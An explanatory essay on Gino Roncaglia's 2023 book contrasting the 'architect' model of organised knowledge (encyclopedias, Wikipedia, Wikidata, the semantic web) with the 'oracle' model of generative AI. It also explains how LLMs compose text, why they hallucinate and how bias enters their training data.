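# Gino Roncaglia on the architect and the oracle as models of digital knowledge

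## What does Roncaglia claim in "L'architetto e l'oracolo"?

*L'architetto e l'oracolo* ("The Architect and the Oracle") is a book by the Italian philosopher Gino Roncaglia about how people produce and organise knowledge in digital form. Laterza published it in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's launch, with the subtitle "Digital forms of knowledge from Wikipedia to ChatGPT". Roncaglia contrasts two models and wants them to work together. In the architect model, people organise knowledge as systematically and controllably as they can, typically in encyclopedias and library catalogues. In the oracle model, generative AI (software that composes new text or images on request) produces answers from statistical patterns, and nobody can fully predict or explain how it arrives at a given answer.

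### The author and his earlier question

Roncaglia is a full professor in the department of philosophy, communication and performing arts at Roma Tre University in Rome, according to *L'AI tra tecnologia e filosofia*, an October 2026 interview in Corriere del Ticino. Older pages list him as an associate professor. One of these, Centro Nexa's announcement of a 2024 talk in Turin (*168° Mercoledì di Nexa*), lists his subjects as digital humanities, philosophy of information and digital publishing. He also helped to draft Italy's national plan for digital schooling. His books include *La quarta rivoluzione* (2010), on the future of reading, and *Filosofia dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), on neural networks and the problem of machine understanding.

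*L'età della frammentazione* ("The Age of Fragmentation", 2018) came between those two, and the question of the 2023 book starts there. Fragmentation is Roncaglia's word for the dominance of short, disconnected content online. His essay *Scuola e mondo digitale* summarises the 2018 argument by comparing the history of the internet with that of human societies. In the early 1980s the few users were hunter-gatherers, who moved from server to server in search of scarce material. The web then brought settlements, which were sites with a home page and a more or less resident public. Crafts and trade followed after 2000, as users made their own content and feeds carried it from site to site. A feed is a sequence of separate small items, such as Facebook status updates, and Roncaglia likens it to a caravan in which each wagon holds one item, usually a simple one.

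He hoped that the next age would be one of cathedrals. On his account, the web by then had plenty of "horizontal" complexity, meaning connections between items, but little "vertical" complexity, meaning structure inside them. Vertical complexity is found in a long work whose parts depend on one another, as the ninth chapter of a textbook depends on the third, and linking a thousand posts does not produce it. In her review, *Gino Roncaglia, L’età della frammentazione*, Sardo (2018) quotes a question from the back cover of the 2018 book about whether the new generations will be able to build this age of complex digital content.

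Roncaglia's question came from a practical concern about students. He wrote that they are very good at combining text, image and sound and at moving quickly between items, but decidedly less good at finding, producing and judging structured information. He repeats the worry in the 2023 book. Vivarelli (2024), in a review also called *L’architetto e l’oracolo*, quotes his warning on page 9 that the decline of complex content "risks reducing our ability to understand reality".

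The comparison with human societies is loose, and Roncaglia himself grants that such analogies have strong limits. It makes cathedrals look like the natural next stage, one that Sardo calls both very likely and desirable. But the sequence doesn't explain why cathedrals should come next.

### Digital as a format

Roncaglia bases his case for expecting complexity on the claim that digital is only a format for encoding information, a phrase Vivarelli cites from page 10. He is replying to critics who think brevity is part of the digital medium, so that only a return to paper could cure fragmentation. In an English-language interview, Imminent's *Between the Architect and the Oracle*, he notes that a tweet and a 300-page novel can both be stored digitally, and so can a half-minute clip and a 30-hour film.

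If the format is neutral as to length, fragmentation must have other causes. Roncaglia lists them in the essay on schools: amateurs made most of the content, feeds distributed it item by item, connections were slow, and mobile phones then favoured whatever could circulate fast. These circumstances could all have been different, which is why Sardo describes fragmentation, in Roncaglia's view, as contingent and not structural.

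Wikipedia alone is enough to refute the claim that digital content must be short. But people may still not go on to build and read long structured works, because the causes of short content can last a long time even if they are contingent. Slow connections disappear as networks improve, while feeds and phones remain in daily use. Roncaglia told Imminent that he sees signs of a turn towards longer content in the move from Facebook and Twitter towards platforms such as Medium and Substack, which carry longer writing, and in the gradual lengthening of YouTube videos. He offers these as observations, without figures.

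In the essay on schools, Roncaglia also mentioned artificial intelligence as a possible producer of complex content, but thought its systematic spread was still fairly far off. By 2023 ChatGPT was in wide use, and the neural network had joined the encyclopedia as a possible way to build complexity online. "L'architetto e l'oracolo" is about both.

### Two programs from *The Matrix*

Roncaglia took his title figures, the Architect and the Oracle, from the *Matrix* science-fiction films, in which machines keep humanity inside a simulated world. Both characters are AI systems. The Architect, as Roncaglia describes him to Imminent, appears as an elderly white man in an immaculate office at the top of a skyscraper and stands for knowledge as power, organised and structured. The Oracle is a Black woman who receives visitors in her kitchen and works through empathy.

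Roncaglia uses the architect and the oracle to make a point about knowledge in general, which would hold even without computers. As soon as people know something, they start to organise it. His main example is schools, which organise knowledge through year groups, disciplines, textbooks and curricula. He credits this order with passing knowledge reliably from one generation to the next, but argues that something always escapes it. Settled knowledge is easy to teach, but a field whose boundaries keep moving, such as AI, is hard to fit into a syllabus. He says generative AI brings out this less orderly side of knowledge because it works by statistics and probability and its behaviour is difficult to predict.

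Roncaglia uses little of the film's Oracle, keeping the unpredictability but not the empathy. The plot also supplies the idea of collaboration, with which he concludes. Capaccioni (2025), in *Gino Roncaglia, L'architetto e l'oracolo*, calls the title a "nerd" reference to two very different AIs that have no choice but to collaborate.

### How he builds the book

*L'architetto e l'oracolo* has twenty-one short chapters in four parts. Part one goes from fragmentation through early online services and CD-ROM encyclopedias to Wikipedia and the semantic web, the project of publishing web data with explicit, machine-readable meaning. In part two, Roncaglia explains neural networks and generative AI and ends with nine theses, many of them about books and publishing. Part three is about personal memories in digital form and the theory of the extended mind, which holds that external aids such as notebooks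 and computers can count as parts of a person's mind. Part four is about science fiction: Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* cycle, Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash*, and *The Virtual Librarian* by Ted and Bob Rockwell, which all feature imagined libraries or librarians.

Roncaglia makes the general case for collaboration only briefly, in the book's conclusions. These take up at most four pages, since the table of contents from Laterza (2023) lists the conclusions at page 189 and the notes at page 193. Vivarelli treats the proposal as a hope that Roncaglia expresses at the close, which seems right for something so short.

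Part three makes the contrast more concrete. Turbanti (2024), in *Tra semantizzazione del sapere e "fantasia" generativa*, quotes a passage from page 124 in which Roncaglia divides the work of an archive between the architect and the oracle. The architect preserves documents, describes them and finds particular ones. The oracle uses the same documents as raw material for new content, and can do so even when nobody has put them in order.

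### The thesis in four steps

Put together from the passages that reviewers quote and from Roncaglia's own summaries, the argument runs as follows.

1. People have traditionally organised knowledge architecturally. They decide on principles and sort things accordingly. In the Centro Nexa announcement the examples are encyclopedias, systems of cataloguing, and the division of teaching into disciplines.
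2. This method cannot keep pace with the growth of information. Somebody has to label each item, and on page 190, which Vivarelli quotes, Roncaglia calls the attempt to keep up "almost desperate". Ontologies, formal lists of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations allowed between them, had "seemed the right tool" for restoring the architect's role, as Turbanti quotes from the same page.
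3. Generative AI copes surprisingly well with information that nobody has organised. Vivarelli quotes page 191, where Roncaglia credits it with mastering and reusing large quantities of such material "in surprisingly effective forms".
4. The two models should therefore collaborate. Roncaglia took the idea to librarians a month after publication: his abstract for the congress of the Italian library association, in AIB (2023), announces a reflection on the "possibility" of such a collaboration.

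The book's epigraphs show the scale behind the claim about growth. Vivarelli traces the figures from 350 million characters for an encyclopedia commissioned by a Chinese emperor, to four billion for Wikipedia, to many hundreds of billions for the texts used to train systems like ChatGPT.

Roncaglia does not conclude that the oracle should replace the architect, even though he argues that labelling cannot keep up and that generative AI does well without labels. He must therefore hold that the architect model provides something the oracle model lacks, a premise missing from the argument so far but found in his interviews. He tells Imminent that "the oracle must not destroy the architect" because education depends on shared standards and comparable results. In the conversation that closes Vivarelli's review, he describes the architect's traditional fields as ones in which precise information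 is vital. But he also holds that generative AI has proved "too good" for the architect simply to dismiss it, in a line that Turbanti quotes from page 72.

The idea of coping with unorganised information is also ambiguous. It can mean getting a good answer out of a mass of unsorted documents, or sorting the documents so that other people can find and check them, and success at the first is weak evidence of success at the second. Roncaglia discusses sorting in the last of his nine theses. By Turbanti's account, he predicted in 2023 that generative AI would produce metadata (descriptive labels such as author, date and subject) for very large collections and turn mixed data into well-described databases. He also concedes, as Turbanti reports from page 191, that nobody created these systems to order the web, and that they could make the disorder worse by adding to the quantity of data on it.

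### How far the metaphor goes

Roncaglia tells Vivarelli that the architect and the oracle in his title are "only a metaphor", and he tells Imminent, speaking of generative AI, "I wouldn't say it works like an oracle". He is not entirely consistent about this. Turbanti quotes the phrase "complex probabilistic oracles" from page 97 of the book, and in the Centro Nexa abstract Roncaglia suggests that "predictive oracles" may be a better description than "stochastic parrots", the label that the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues made famous in 2021.

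These remarks are compatible if "oracle" describes the position of the person asking rather than how the machine works. Colasanti (2024) reads the word roughly this way in *Il sapere digitale*, where an oracle is someone who will not reveal a method or perhaps has none. Generative AI does have a method, and engineers know a good deal about it, which is why Roncaglia prefers "grey box" to "black box". He points out to Vivarelli that the quality of the output varies with factors that can in principle be specified, including the training texts, the design of the network and the wording of the request.

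In *Intelligenze artificiali generative e mediazione informativa* (2023), an article published four months before the book, Roncaglia describes the intermediate layers of today's neural networks as "almost completely opaque". The network changes its own internal values during training, and the programmers do not know the state of each artificial neuron. Three years later he still tells Corriere del Ticino that the gap between the known low-level mechanisms and the systems' behaviour is wide enough to make interpretation indispensable.

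The architect and the oracle differ in control and predictability. A cataloguer decides where a book belongs and can give the rule behind the decision, so a colleague who applies the same rule should put the book in the same place. A large language model (LLM), the kind of generative AI behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The developers choose the texts and the training method, but they do not choose the sentences the model later produces and cannot work them out beforehand from a set of rules.

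One consequence is the loss of provenance, the record of where a statement comes from, which lets a reader check it. An editor who controls an encyclopedia entry can attach a source to each statement. Training an LLM blends the influence of a vast number of texts into a single set of numerical values, so a sentence it generates comes with no record of the texts behind it. A system that looks up documents before it answers can give the reader sources to check without making its wording any easier to predict.

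## What does the architect's model gain, and where does it reach its limits?

Roncaglia follows the architect model through the history of digital encyclopedias. In the book, as Turbanti summarises it, this history has five stages: text services on telephone lines from the early 1980s, multimedia CD-ROMs, web encyclopedias such as Wikipedia, semantic encyclopedias that software can query, and perhaps a future stage that adds generative AI to the semantic kind. Two years before the book, and a year before ChatGPT appeared, Roncaglia (2021) had listed only the first four stages in *Encyclopedias and encyclopedism in the era of the Web* and saw "little doubt" that online encyclopedias would keep developing in the semantic direction.

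### From dial-up text to Encarta

The first stage changed how people reached an encyclopedia but not its text. In 1980 the library organisation OCLC announced a trial of Channel 2000 in 200 homes around Columbus, Ohio. A television set, a telephone and an adapter gave each household access to a library catalogue and the *Academic American Encyclopedia*. By 1982 the dial-up service CompuServe offered the *World Book Encyclopedia*. Both texts came from print, and readers gained full-text search and the ability to consult them from home.

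CD-ROM encyclopedias added sound and pictures from 1989, and a disc cost only a few dollars to make. Traditional publishers had reason to keep prices high, because they sold printed sets door to door and didn't want to undercut their sales force. Britannica gave its *Compton's* CD-ROM free to buyers of the printed version and charged everyone else $895. Microsoft, which had no printed set to protect, priced the first edition of Encarta at $295 in 1993 and sold 10,000 copies. The next edition, released a few months later at $99, sold 350,000 in its first year. Britannica cut the price of the *Britannica* disc to $995 in 1995 and $200 in 1996. That year, a private investor bought the company's brand and resources for $135 million.

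Roncaglia concludes that Encarta, not Wikipedia, broke the market for printed encyclopedias. Wikipedia could not have done so, since it began only in 2001. It is less clear that Encarta did the damage alone, because Roncaglia reports that Britannica's sales halved between 1990 and 1995, and Encarta arrived in the middle of that period. Wikipedia did displace Encarta. By January 2009 Wikipedia had 97% of US visits to online encyclopedias and Encarta had 1.27%, and Microsoft closed Encarta that year.

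Britannica's loss to Encarta doesn't count against the architect model, because Encarta was a cheaper way of selling the same kind of ordered knowledge. Encarta had a professional editorial staff, and Microsoft started from articles it had licensed from a printed encyclopedia, *Funk & Wagnalls*.

### How Wikipedia becomes reliable

Readers trust a traditional encyclopedia because known experts write the entries and professional editors check them. Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger tried to bring this system to the web in March 2000 with Nupedia, where volunteer experts wrote entries and other experts reviewed them, but it produced few entries. Wikipedia, which they launched the following January, let anyone edit, so its authority had to come from how people wrote and revised entries together.

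Wikipedia's rules require editors to cite reliable sources, especially on controversial topics and living people. A reader can then check a sentence without knowing who wrote it. The wiki software keeps every version of an entry, so anyone can see the latest change and restore the previous text. Administrators can also lock an entry temporarily or block a vandal's network address.

Under the neutral point of view rule, editors should describe the main positions on a disputed question in proportion to their prominence, without taking sides. Roncaglia doubts that complete neutrality exists. He treats the rule as an ideal that contributors have to "pretend" is real. His example is an Israeli and a Palestinian who must negotiate one text on the Arab-Israeli conflict. They negotiate on the entry's discussion page, which occasional readers rarely open.

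Roncaglia relies on a comparison published in the journal *Nature* in 2005 as evidence that the system works. *Nature* gave experts pairs of entries on scientific topics, one from Wikipedia and one from Britannica, without saying which was which. In 42 pairs, they found 162 errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per entry in Wikipedia and three in Britannica. They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia. Roncaglia calls the difference minimal, with a slight advantage for Britannica. That is a little generous to Wikipedia, which had about a third more faults. Britannica's editors objected that *Nature* had sent some reviewers extracts or rearranged text instead of whole articles, and had not checked whether the alleged errors were real, but *Nature* stood by its results.

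Later studies had more mixed results. In 2008 Lucy Holman Rector compared nine historical Wikipedia entries with other reference works and put Wikipedia's accuracy at 80%, against about 95% for the others. Roncaglia mentions her result but considers the data old. In 2018 Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared articles on US politics and found Wikipedia's more slanted than Britannica's, though the difference was smaller for articles that Wikipedia's editors had revised more often.

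The effect of revision fits Roncaglia's explanation. He argues that reliability increases with the number of edits and editors, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with the right knowledge. But if he is right, the favourable verdict applies mainly to heavily edited English entries. The 42 science articles from 2005 are then poor evidence about a rarely visited biography in a smaller language. Turbanti adds that Wikipedia may contain much more serious errors than a traditional encyclopedia, which an average can hide.

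### From pages to data

To get one fact from a Wikipedia entry, a program has to interpret the prose. The semantic web, which the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee proposed in the 1990s, would publish the fact in a form the program can use directly.

The first requirement is an ontology. A simple one for biographies could contain two kinds of thing, persons and places, and a relation "born in" that always leads from a person to a place. The Resource Description Framework (RDF), a standard format for web data, then expresses each fact as a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as "Albert Ducrocq, born in, Versailles". The subject and predicate have web identifiers, and so does the object unless it is a plain value such as a date. Two databases can therefore refer to the same person even if they spell his name differently. If the publisher also puts the data under an open licence and links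 them to identifiers in other datasets, the result is linked open data.

The book's example is DBpedia, a database of structured facts that software extracts from Wikipedia entries. In his 2021 paper, Roncaglia describes how a voice assistant could use it to answer the question "How old is the President?" The assistant uses the speaker's location to work out which country's president the speaker means and finds the name. It then looks up that person's entry, reads the date of birth from a field and calculates the age.

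Turbanti's account of the book omits Wikidata, the other large database that grew out of Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, launched it in October 2012. DBpedia takes its facts from finished entries, whereas contributors to Wikidata enter statements directly as data, which every language edition of Wikipedia can use. *Wikidata, Intelligenza Artificiale e Le Province d'Italia* (2025), a set of slides, gives the example of asking how many street lamps stand in Florentine streets named after poets. No encyclopedia has an article on that, but a database can compute the answer if someone has entered data on the lamps.

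### One fact about Albert Ducrocq

Albert Ducrocq was a French science writer and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Roncaglia includes him among the forerunners of the digital encyclopedia because in 1954 he built an "electronic informant" that matched young people with careers suited to their tastes, abilities and school results. Two years earlier, Ducrocq had built Calliope, a machine that generated text and poetry, so his work arguably fits both the architect and the oracle of the book's title.

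The German Literature Archive holds a record for him, DLA Marbach's *Ducrocq, Albert (1921-2001)*, with 9 July 1921 as his date of birth. As a triple, the fact looks like this:

| Part | In words | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Albert Ducrocq | 56609059 in VIAF, an international file of library name records; 11900940 in the French national library's data.bnf.fr |
| Predicate | date of birth | P569 in Wikidata |
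| Object | 9 July 1921 | none, since a date is a plain value |

A user can then ask Wikidata for the date in SPARQL, the query language for RDF data:

```
SELECT ?date WHERE {
  ?person wdt:P214 "56609059" .
  ?person wdt:P569 ?date .
}
```

P214 is Wikidata's property for a VIAF number. The second line finds the person with that number, and the third retrieves his date of birth. The query returns the date if Wikidata's item on Ducrocq contains both the number and the date. The result doesn't depend on the user's language or the spelling of the name.

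The triple itself has no place for a source. Wikidata therefore gives each statement its own identifier, to which contributors can attach references, so a second query can retrieve the source of the date. DLA Marbach lists its sources for the record as a whole: the Library of Congress name file, a German library network and the French Wikipedia as it stood on 5 November 2010. This list is useful because it shows that the archive consulted Wikipedia, so if the two agree about Ducrocq, their agreement may not be independent confirmation.

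Ducrocq's case also shows how a gap in an encyclopedia can be filled. On page 22 of the book, Roncaglia points out that the Italian Wikipedia has no entry on Ducrocq and hopes for one. By May 2024, when Turbanti checked, somebody had written it, although the English edition still had none. A reader who searches for an entry can see that it is missing and add it. But in this case it took a specialist who already knew about Ducrocq to notice the gap, because readers don't search for people they have never heard of.

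### Cost, bias and the "oases"

Roncaglia writes that linked open data gave the architect "very powerful tools" against fragmentation (p. 65, quoted by Vivarelli), but they cover only selected parts of the available information. This is partly because semantic architecture, as Turbanti observes, proved too expensive to build on a large scale, above all for the great majority of web data, which has no order to begin with. The large portals that exist draw on library catalogues and authority files, where librarians had already done most of the sorting.

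*Committenze semantiche* describes a Wikidata model of the art patronage of the Buonaccorsi, a prominent family of Macerata in the 17th and 18th centuries. Even this small project needed more than 400 entities, with references for the statements about them. The model is precise and reusable, but it covers only one family, while new material appears online faster than anyone can label it.

Bias is a separate problem, since more labour would not necessarily remove it. Most Wikipedia contributors are men, and Roncaglia also reports that Western culture is over-represented, that commercial and political interests lie behind some edits, and that the review procedures themselves may distort results. He suggested in 2021 that structured data might solve some of these problems. Structured data can at least make bias easier to measure, because a query can count the biographies of women. But DBpedia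 takes its facts from Wikipedia and so inherits its omissions.

The categories can be biased too. The Digital Orientalist's *From Rigid Taxonomies to Networks of Relationships* (2025) criticises the standard catalogue card for Arabic, Persian and Ottoman manuscripts, which has fixed fields for author, title, date and place. The article traces this approach to the colonial era and argues that such cards record who and what but rarely why and how. An ontology can include more relations than a card has fields, but somebody still has to choose which ones.

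Even with good categories, the separate projects might never join up. The library scholar Riccardo Ridi (2023), in *Intelligenza artificiale e web semantico*, describes them as small "oases" of data that machines can process more easily than the surrounding web. He thinks they are extremely unlikely to merge into a single semantic space, given their number, size and rate of updating compared with the growth of the web as a whole. Local projects like these are still appearing, including *CLEF 2.0* (2025), cataloguing software that Italian heritage projects use to create linked open data from the start.

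Ridi's other argument is about people. In 2001 Berners-Lee and two colleagues imagined a brother and sister, Pete and Lucy, whose software agents arrange their mother's medical treatment by comparing clinics, insurance, ratings and diaries. For this to work, Ridi says, doctors would have to type out every treatment in full, and health providers would have to agree on one standard and keep their data current. Families would have to put their real priorities into a shared calendar, and somebody would have to rate clinics competently and impartially. The agents' makers could also steer Pete and Lucy towards certain choices for commercial or political reasons.

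This second argument is more durable. The comparison with the growth of the web assumes that labelling will stay expensive, which automation could change, but cheap labels would not make a clinic publish honest waiting times. In a shorter statement, *Semantic web* (2021), Ridi still calls improving metadata on the web "sensible, realistic, useful", and he thinks local projects are worth pursuing if they have money for maintenance as well as for the launch.

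### Is Wikipedia really the architect's work?

Roncaglia treats Wikipedia as a success of the architect model, describing it to Imminent as a case of "individual contributions slotting into a solid editorial structure". Colasanti thinks advance planning is only part of the explanation. He also sees a principle at work that is foreign to the architect model: many authors, often without special authority and sometimes in open conflict, revise one another's text, and the best versions survive. He compares this to natural selection and sees the same obscure, unplanned organisation, in a stronger form, in generative AI.

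Wikipedia's history supports him on the planning. Nupedia was the more architectural project, and it failed. Nobody lists the entries Wikipedia should have and assigns them to authors, so the Italian edition could go more than twenty years without one on Ducrocq. Even the editorial structure has changed through argument among contributors. Wikipedia's basic principles once stated that there were no firm rules except the five general principles. After a lively debate in 2010, contributors dropped that exception, so the five principles were no longer firm either. The wording of the principles also varies between language editions.

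The comparison with natural selection works less well for the edits themselves, because editors choose between versions on purpose and can give reasons and cite sources. The best version also doesn't always survive, since a persistent editor can outlast a better-informed one. The similarity to generative AI is weaker still, because an LLM has no equivalent of an entry's history, where anyone can see which account or network address made each change and undo it.

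Wikipedia is therefore a hybrid, as Colasanti suggests. A printed encyclopedia combines a plan made in advance with control over each statement. Wikipedia largely does without the plan but keeps the control through citations and a history of every change, which let readers check unplanned entries.

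## What does the oracle's model gain, and what does it lose?

An LLM can answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose, but it lacks Wikipedia's citations and edit history. In his June 2023 article for librarians, *Intelligenze artificiali generative e mediazione informativa*, Roncaglia explains how LLMs produce such answers.

Roncaglia starts with the researchers who founded AI in the 1950s. They assumed that intelligence is mainly linguistic, and that language follows rules precise enough to program. This was in effect an architect's approach to language, in which people write the rules and the machine applies them. Doubts grew from the 1970s, partly because no formal model could satisfactorily account for how people use language. Roncaglia thinks generative AI partly revives the old ambition, but with statistics, large amounts of data and neural networks in place of logic and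 explicit programming.

### How an LLM writes a sentence

Developers first divide the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Roncaglia's example is the Italian *dinosauro*, which one system might split into "dino" and "sauro" and another into "dino", "saur" and "o". The network then predicts each token in the text from the ones before it. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and reduces the error by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one artificial neuron affects another. Nobody has to label anything at this stage, because the right answer is already in the text, so generative AI avoids the labelling work that held back the semantic web.

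During training, each token gets an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token and its typical contexts. Tokens with similar uses end up with similar numbers in some positions, and tokens that often occur together do so in others. These positions don't usually correspond to categories such as "noun" or "animal", whereas in an ontology somebody has chosen and named every category.

An embedding alone can't show which meaning of an ambiguous word the writer intended. The Italian *pesca*, for example, means both "peach" and "fishing". The transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, handles this with a mechanism called attention. For each token the network computes three more lists of numbers, the query, the key and the value. It compares the token's query with the keys of tokens in the surrounding text, converts the matches into weights, and mixes the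 values in those proportions. The numbers for *pesca* then move closer to those for "orange" and "apple" if "fruit" or "juice" is nearby, or to those for "hunting" and "sport" if "fish" or "net" is nearby.

The surrounding text, or context, consists of the user's request, any material supplied with it and the answer so far. An LLM doesn't go back to its training texts when it answers, so Vivarelli's statement that a transformer weighs each token against all the other tokens in the corpus is a slip.

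The GPT models behind ChatGPT produce one token at a time, adding each to the context before predicting the next. Roncaglia points out that this keeps an answer coherent even when it is much longer than the request. Later parts of the text depend on earlier ones, which is part of what he means by complexity, although nobody has planned the whole. Vivarelli quotes him describing this route to complexity as an "organic development, not perfectly controlled and controllable" (p. 69 of the book).

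### A birth year as a probability

Suppose someone asks an LLM when Albert Ducrocq was born. The model has produced the words "Albert Ducrocq was born in" and must now add a year. For simplicity, treat each year as one token and ignore every token except three. The scores below are invented. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

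```
probability of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens
```

| Next token | Score | e^score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 2 | 7.39 | 67% |
| 1920 | 1 | 2.72 | 24% |
| 1931 | 0 | 1.00 | 9% |

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, and produces the right year, 1921, about two times in three. "Albert Ducrocq was born in 1931" is as grammatical as the correct sentence and sounds as confident, so the reader can't tell from the wording whether the year is right.

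Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that divides every score before the softmax step. Roncaglia reports that a temperature of about 0.8 gives more interesting answers than zero. At 0.8, the probability of 1921 rises to 73%. At zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, which here is 1921. If 1920 had scored highest, the model would give that wrong year every time.

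This calculation doesn't record sources. The score of 2 for 1921 might reflect many independent biographies or one mistaken web page that other sites copied. Unlike Wikidata, an LLM has no separate statements to which anyone could attach a reference.

### What this way of writing makes possible

Roncaglia sees the oracle's ability to handle unorganised material as its great strength. An LLM is trained to predict the next token in a text, and every web page already contains the tokens to be predicted, so the pages don't need to be sorted first. Users don't need special preparation either, because they can ask an LLM a question in ordinary Italian or English instead of writing a SPARQL query.

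The answer also adapts to the person asking, whereas a catalogue gives every reader the same record. The whole request becomes part of the context, so a user can ask for the same explanation written for a ten-year-old or at half the length.

Finally, an LLM composes new text. Roncaglia stresses that it neither copies its training texts mechanically nor extracts the most relevant passages from them. In the book's nine theses, as Turbanti summarises them, he expects generative AI to compete with human translators soon and to change summary writing, editorial work and audiobook production. In all these tasks, the user supplies a text and can check the result against it. Asking about an unfamiliar fact is riskier because the user has nothing to check the answer against.

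### Why fluent errors persist

In December 2022 ChatGPT was asked to write an academic article, with a bibliography, on the effects of electric light in medieval Florence. It replied that electricity had lengthened the working day, lit the city at night and encouraged new forms of visual art. The bibliography included an essay by Leonardo da Vinci on the impact of electricity on the arts. Roncaglia compares the reply to that of a badly prepared student facing a trick question. A library catalogue would have been more useful because it would have returned no results.

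By April 2023 a newer version answered that Florence had no electricity in the Middle Ages. Roncaglia thinks that more data helped, but that the main cause may have been supervised training, in which people approve or reject a model's answers and thereby strengthen or weaken the connections that produced them. He expected such training to limit hallucinations without eliminating them, since they come partly from the way the model constructs any answer. (He uses the word more broadly than most, to include offensive claims and apparent displays of emotion.)

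A later paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives a more exact account of why hallucinations persist. It argues that training and testing reward guessing. It traces the errors to ordinary statistics, since a model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones will produce some false ones. Birth years are a good example, because nothing else about Ducrocq indicates that he was born in 1921 rather than 1920.

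The usual tests then make the problem worse by rewarding guesses. Suppose a test gives one point for the right year and nothing for a wrong year or "I don't know". A model that is right 67% of the time when it answers 1921 earns an average of 0.67 points by answering and none by abstaining. Even a guess with a 9% chance of being right is worth making. If the test deducted three points for each wrong answer, the model would lose about a third of a point on average by answering 1921, so abstaining would be better. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main existing tests, because adding a few tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place.

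Human trainers can also make a model's answers worse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so a model trained on their judgements learns to sound certain. Roncaglia was right that supervised training can remove absurdities such as electric light in medieval Florence, but a trainer who doesn't know Ducrocq's birth year may well reward a confident wrong answer.

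*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 mathematical proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM, however much it is trained, can be free of hallucination on all possible inputs. This supports Roncaglia's view that nobody can eliminate the problem entirely. The proof doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about the questions people actually ask, which matters more to a reader or a librarian.

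A model that could signal when it is unsure might help, but the evidence that models can do this is mixed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also cites work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found larger models reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. When a well-calibrated model assigns its answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, however, describes models as systematically overestimating their chances of being right. Good calibration on a list of given options may not carry over to free writing. Even with a perfect signal, the reader would know only how far to trust the year 1921, and would still have to find a document to check it against.

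### Biased texts that nobody can inspect

Roncaglia gives everyday examples of bias. If a user asks ChatGPT for a story, the characters will probably have Western names, and if the story is about an actress, she will probably be very beautiful. The model reproduces regularities in its training texts, and those texts don't represent everyone equally.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, trace how this happens. OpenAI collected the training data for GPT-2, an early model, from pages that Reddit users linked to. A 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Attempts to clean the data can add another distortion. The developers of one large collection removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad words", most of them related to sex. This probably removed some pornography and hate speech,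 but also pages that LGBTQ people wrote for one another.

Wikipedia has the same kinds of bias, as Turbanti notes, but its entries and their history are public. Outsiders could once inspect some training data too. Roncaglia mentions BookCorpus, a collection of about 11,000 free books that developers used for early versions of GPT and that the University of Toronto formerly offered on its website. By 2023 companies had become less open about their data, and he lists this secrecy among the serious problems of generative AI. Secrecy makes bias harder to identify and prevents anyone outside the company from checking whether a particular work was in the training data.

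Bender and colleagues recommend that developers collect only as much data as they can document, and they point to the resources that archives devote to collecting. This remedy follows the architect's model and has that model's usual problem of cost. An LLM gets its range from a huge quantity of text that nobody had to describe first, so a developer who followed the advice would have to accept a much smaller collection or pay for a lot of cataloguing.

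### The dispute about parrots

The same 2021 paper contains the best-known argument against treating LLMs as sources of knowledge. Bender and colleagues regard a language as a system that pairs forms, such as marks on a page, with meanings, and the training data contain only the forms. When people communicate, they have intentions, share some common ground and form an idea of what the other person believes. Readers automatically bring the same habits to a machine's text and find an intention that was never there. The text's coherence is therefore "in the eye of the beholder". On this view, a language model is a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together linguistic forms according to probabilities but "without any reference to meaning".

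The paper's practical concern is accountability. In one of its examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was fluent enough to pass for what he meant. Text from a language model can likewise enter a conversation with no person or organisation responsible for its truth.

Roncaglia replies that LLMs are oracles, not parrots. In Turbanti's summary, he argues that the small size of tokens shows that LLMs don't merely copy, so the comparison with parrots is unfounded. This is a weak argument, since a person can copy a book one letter at a time. The essay by Leonardo is better evidence, because a machine that only copied could hardly have found it anywhere.

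Even so, the reply works mainly against a popular version of the argument. Bender and colleagues use "stochastic" to mean that chance and probability govern how an LLM combines forms, so they don't describe it as a copying machine. But they also warn that the right request can extract specific information from the training data, including personal details, and that larger models are more vulnerable to this. The warning limits Roncaglia's claim, since it means that LLMs can repeat their training data even though they usually compose new text.

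Roncaglia's more interesting reply is that embeddings and attention amount to a "quantitative semantics". The system works only with numbers, but the numbers "embody" a huge amount of information that people would call semantic. For example, the numbers for the Italian word *pesca* move towards "orange" when it means "peach" and towards "hunting" when it means "fishing". He likens this to the idea, associated with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that the meaning of a word is its use. Transformers would then be, among other things, a way of formalising that idea.

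Roncaglia and Bender disagree partly over definitions. Roncaglia distinguishes a narrow sense of semantics, the study of how signs relate to the external world, from a broader one, the study of meaning in general. He concedes that embeddings don't belong to semantics in the narrow sense. Bender (2024), in slides for a talk, defines meaning as a relationship between linguistic form and something external to language, which is close to that narrow sense. She also accepts that words with similar distributions tend to have similar meanings. The two therefore agree that statistics about words carry some information about meaning. Bender thinks this is "nothing like understanding", while Roncaglia thinks it is enough to call LLMs semantic engines.

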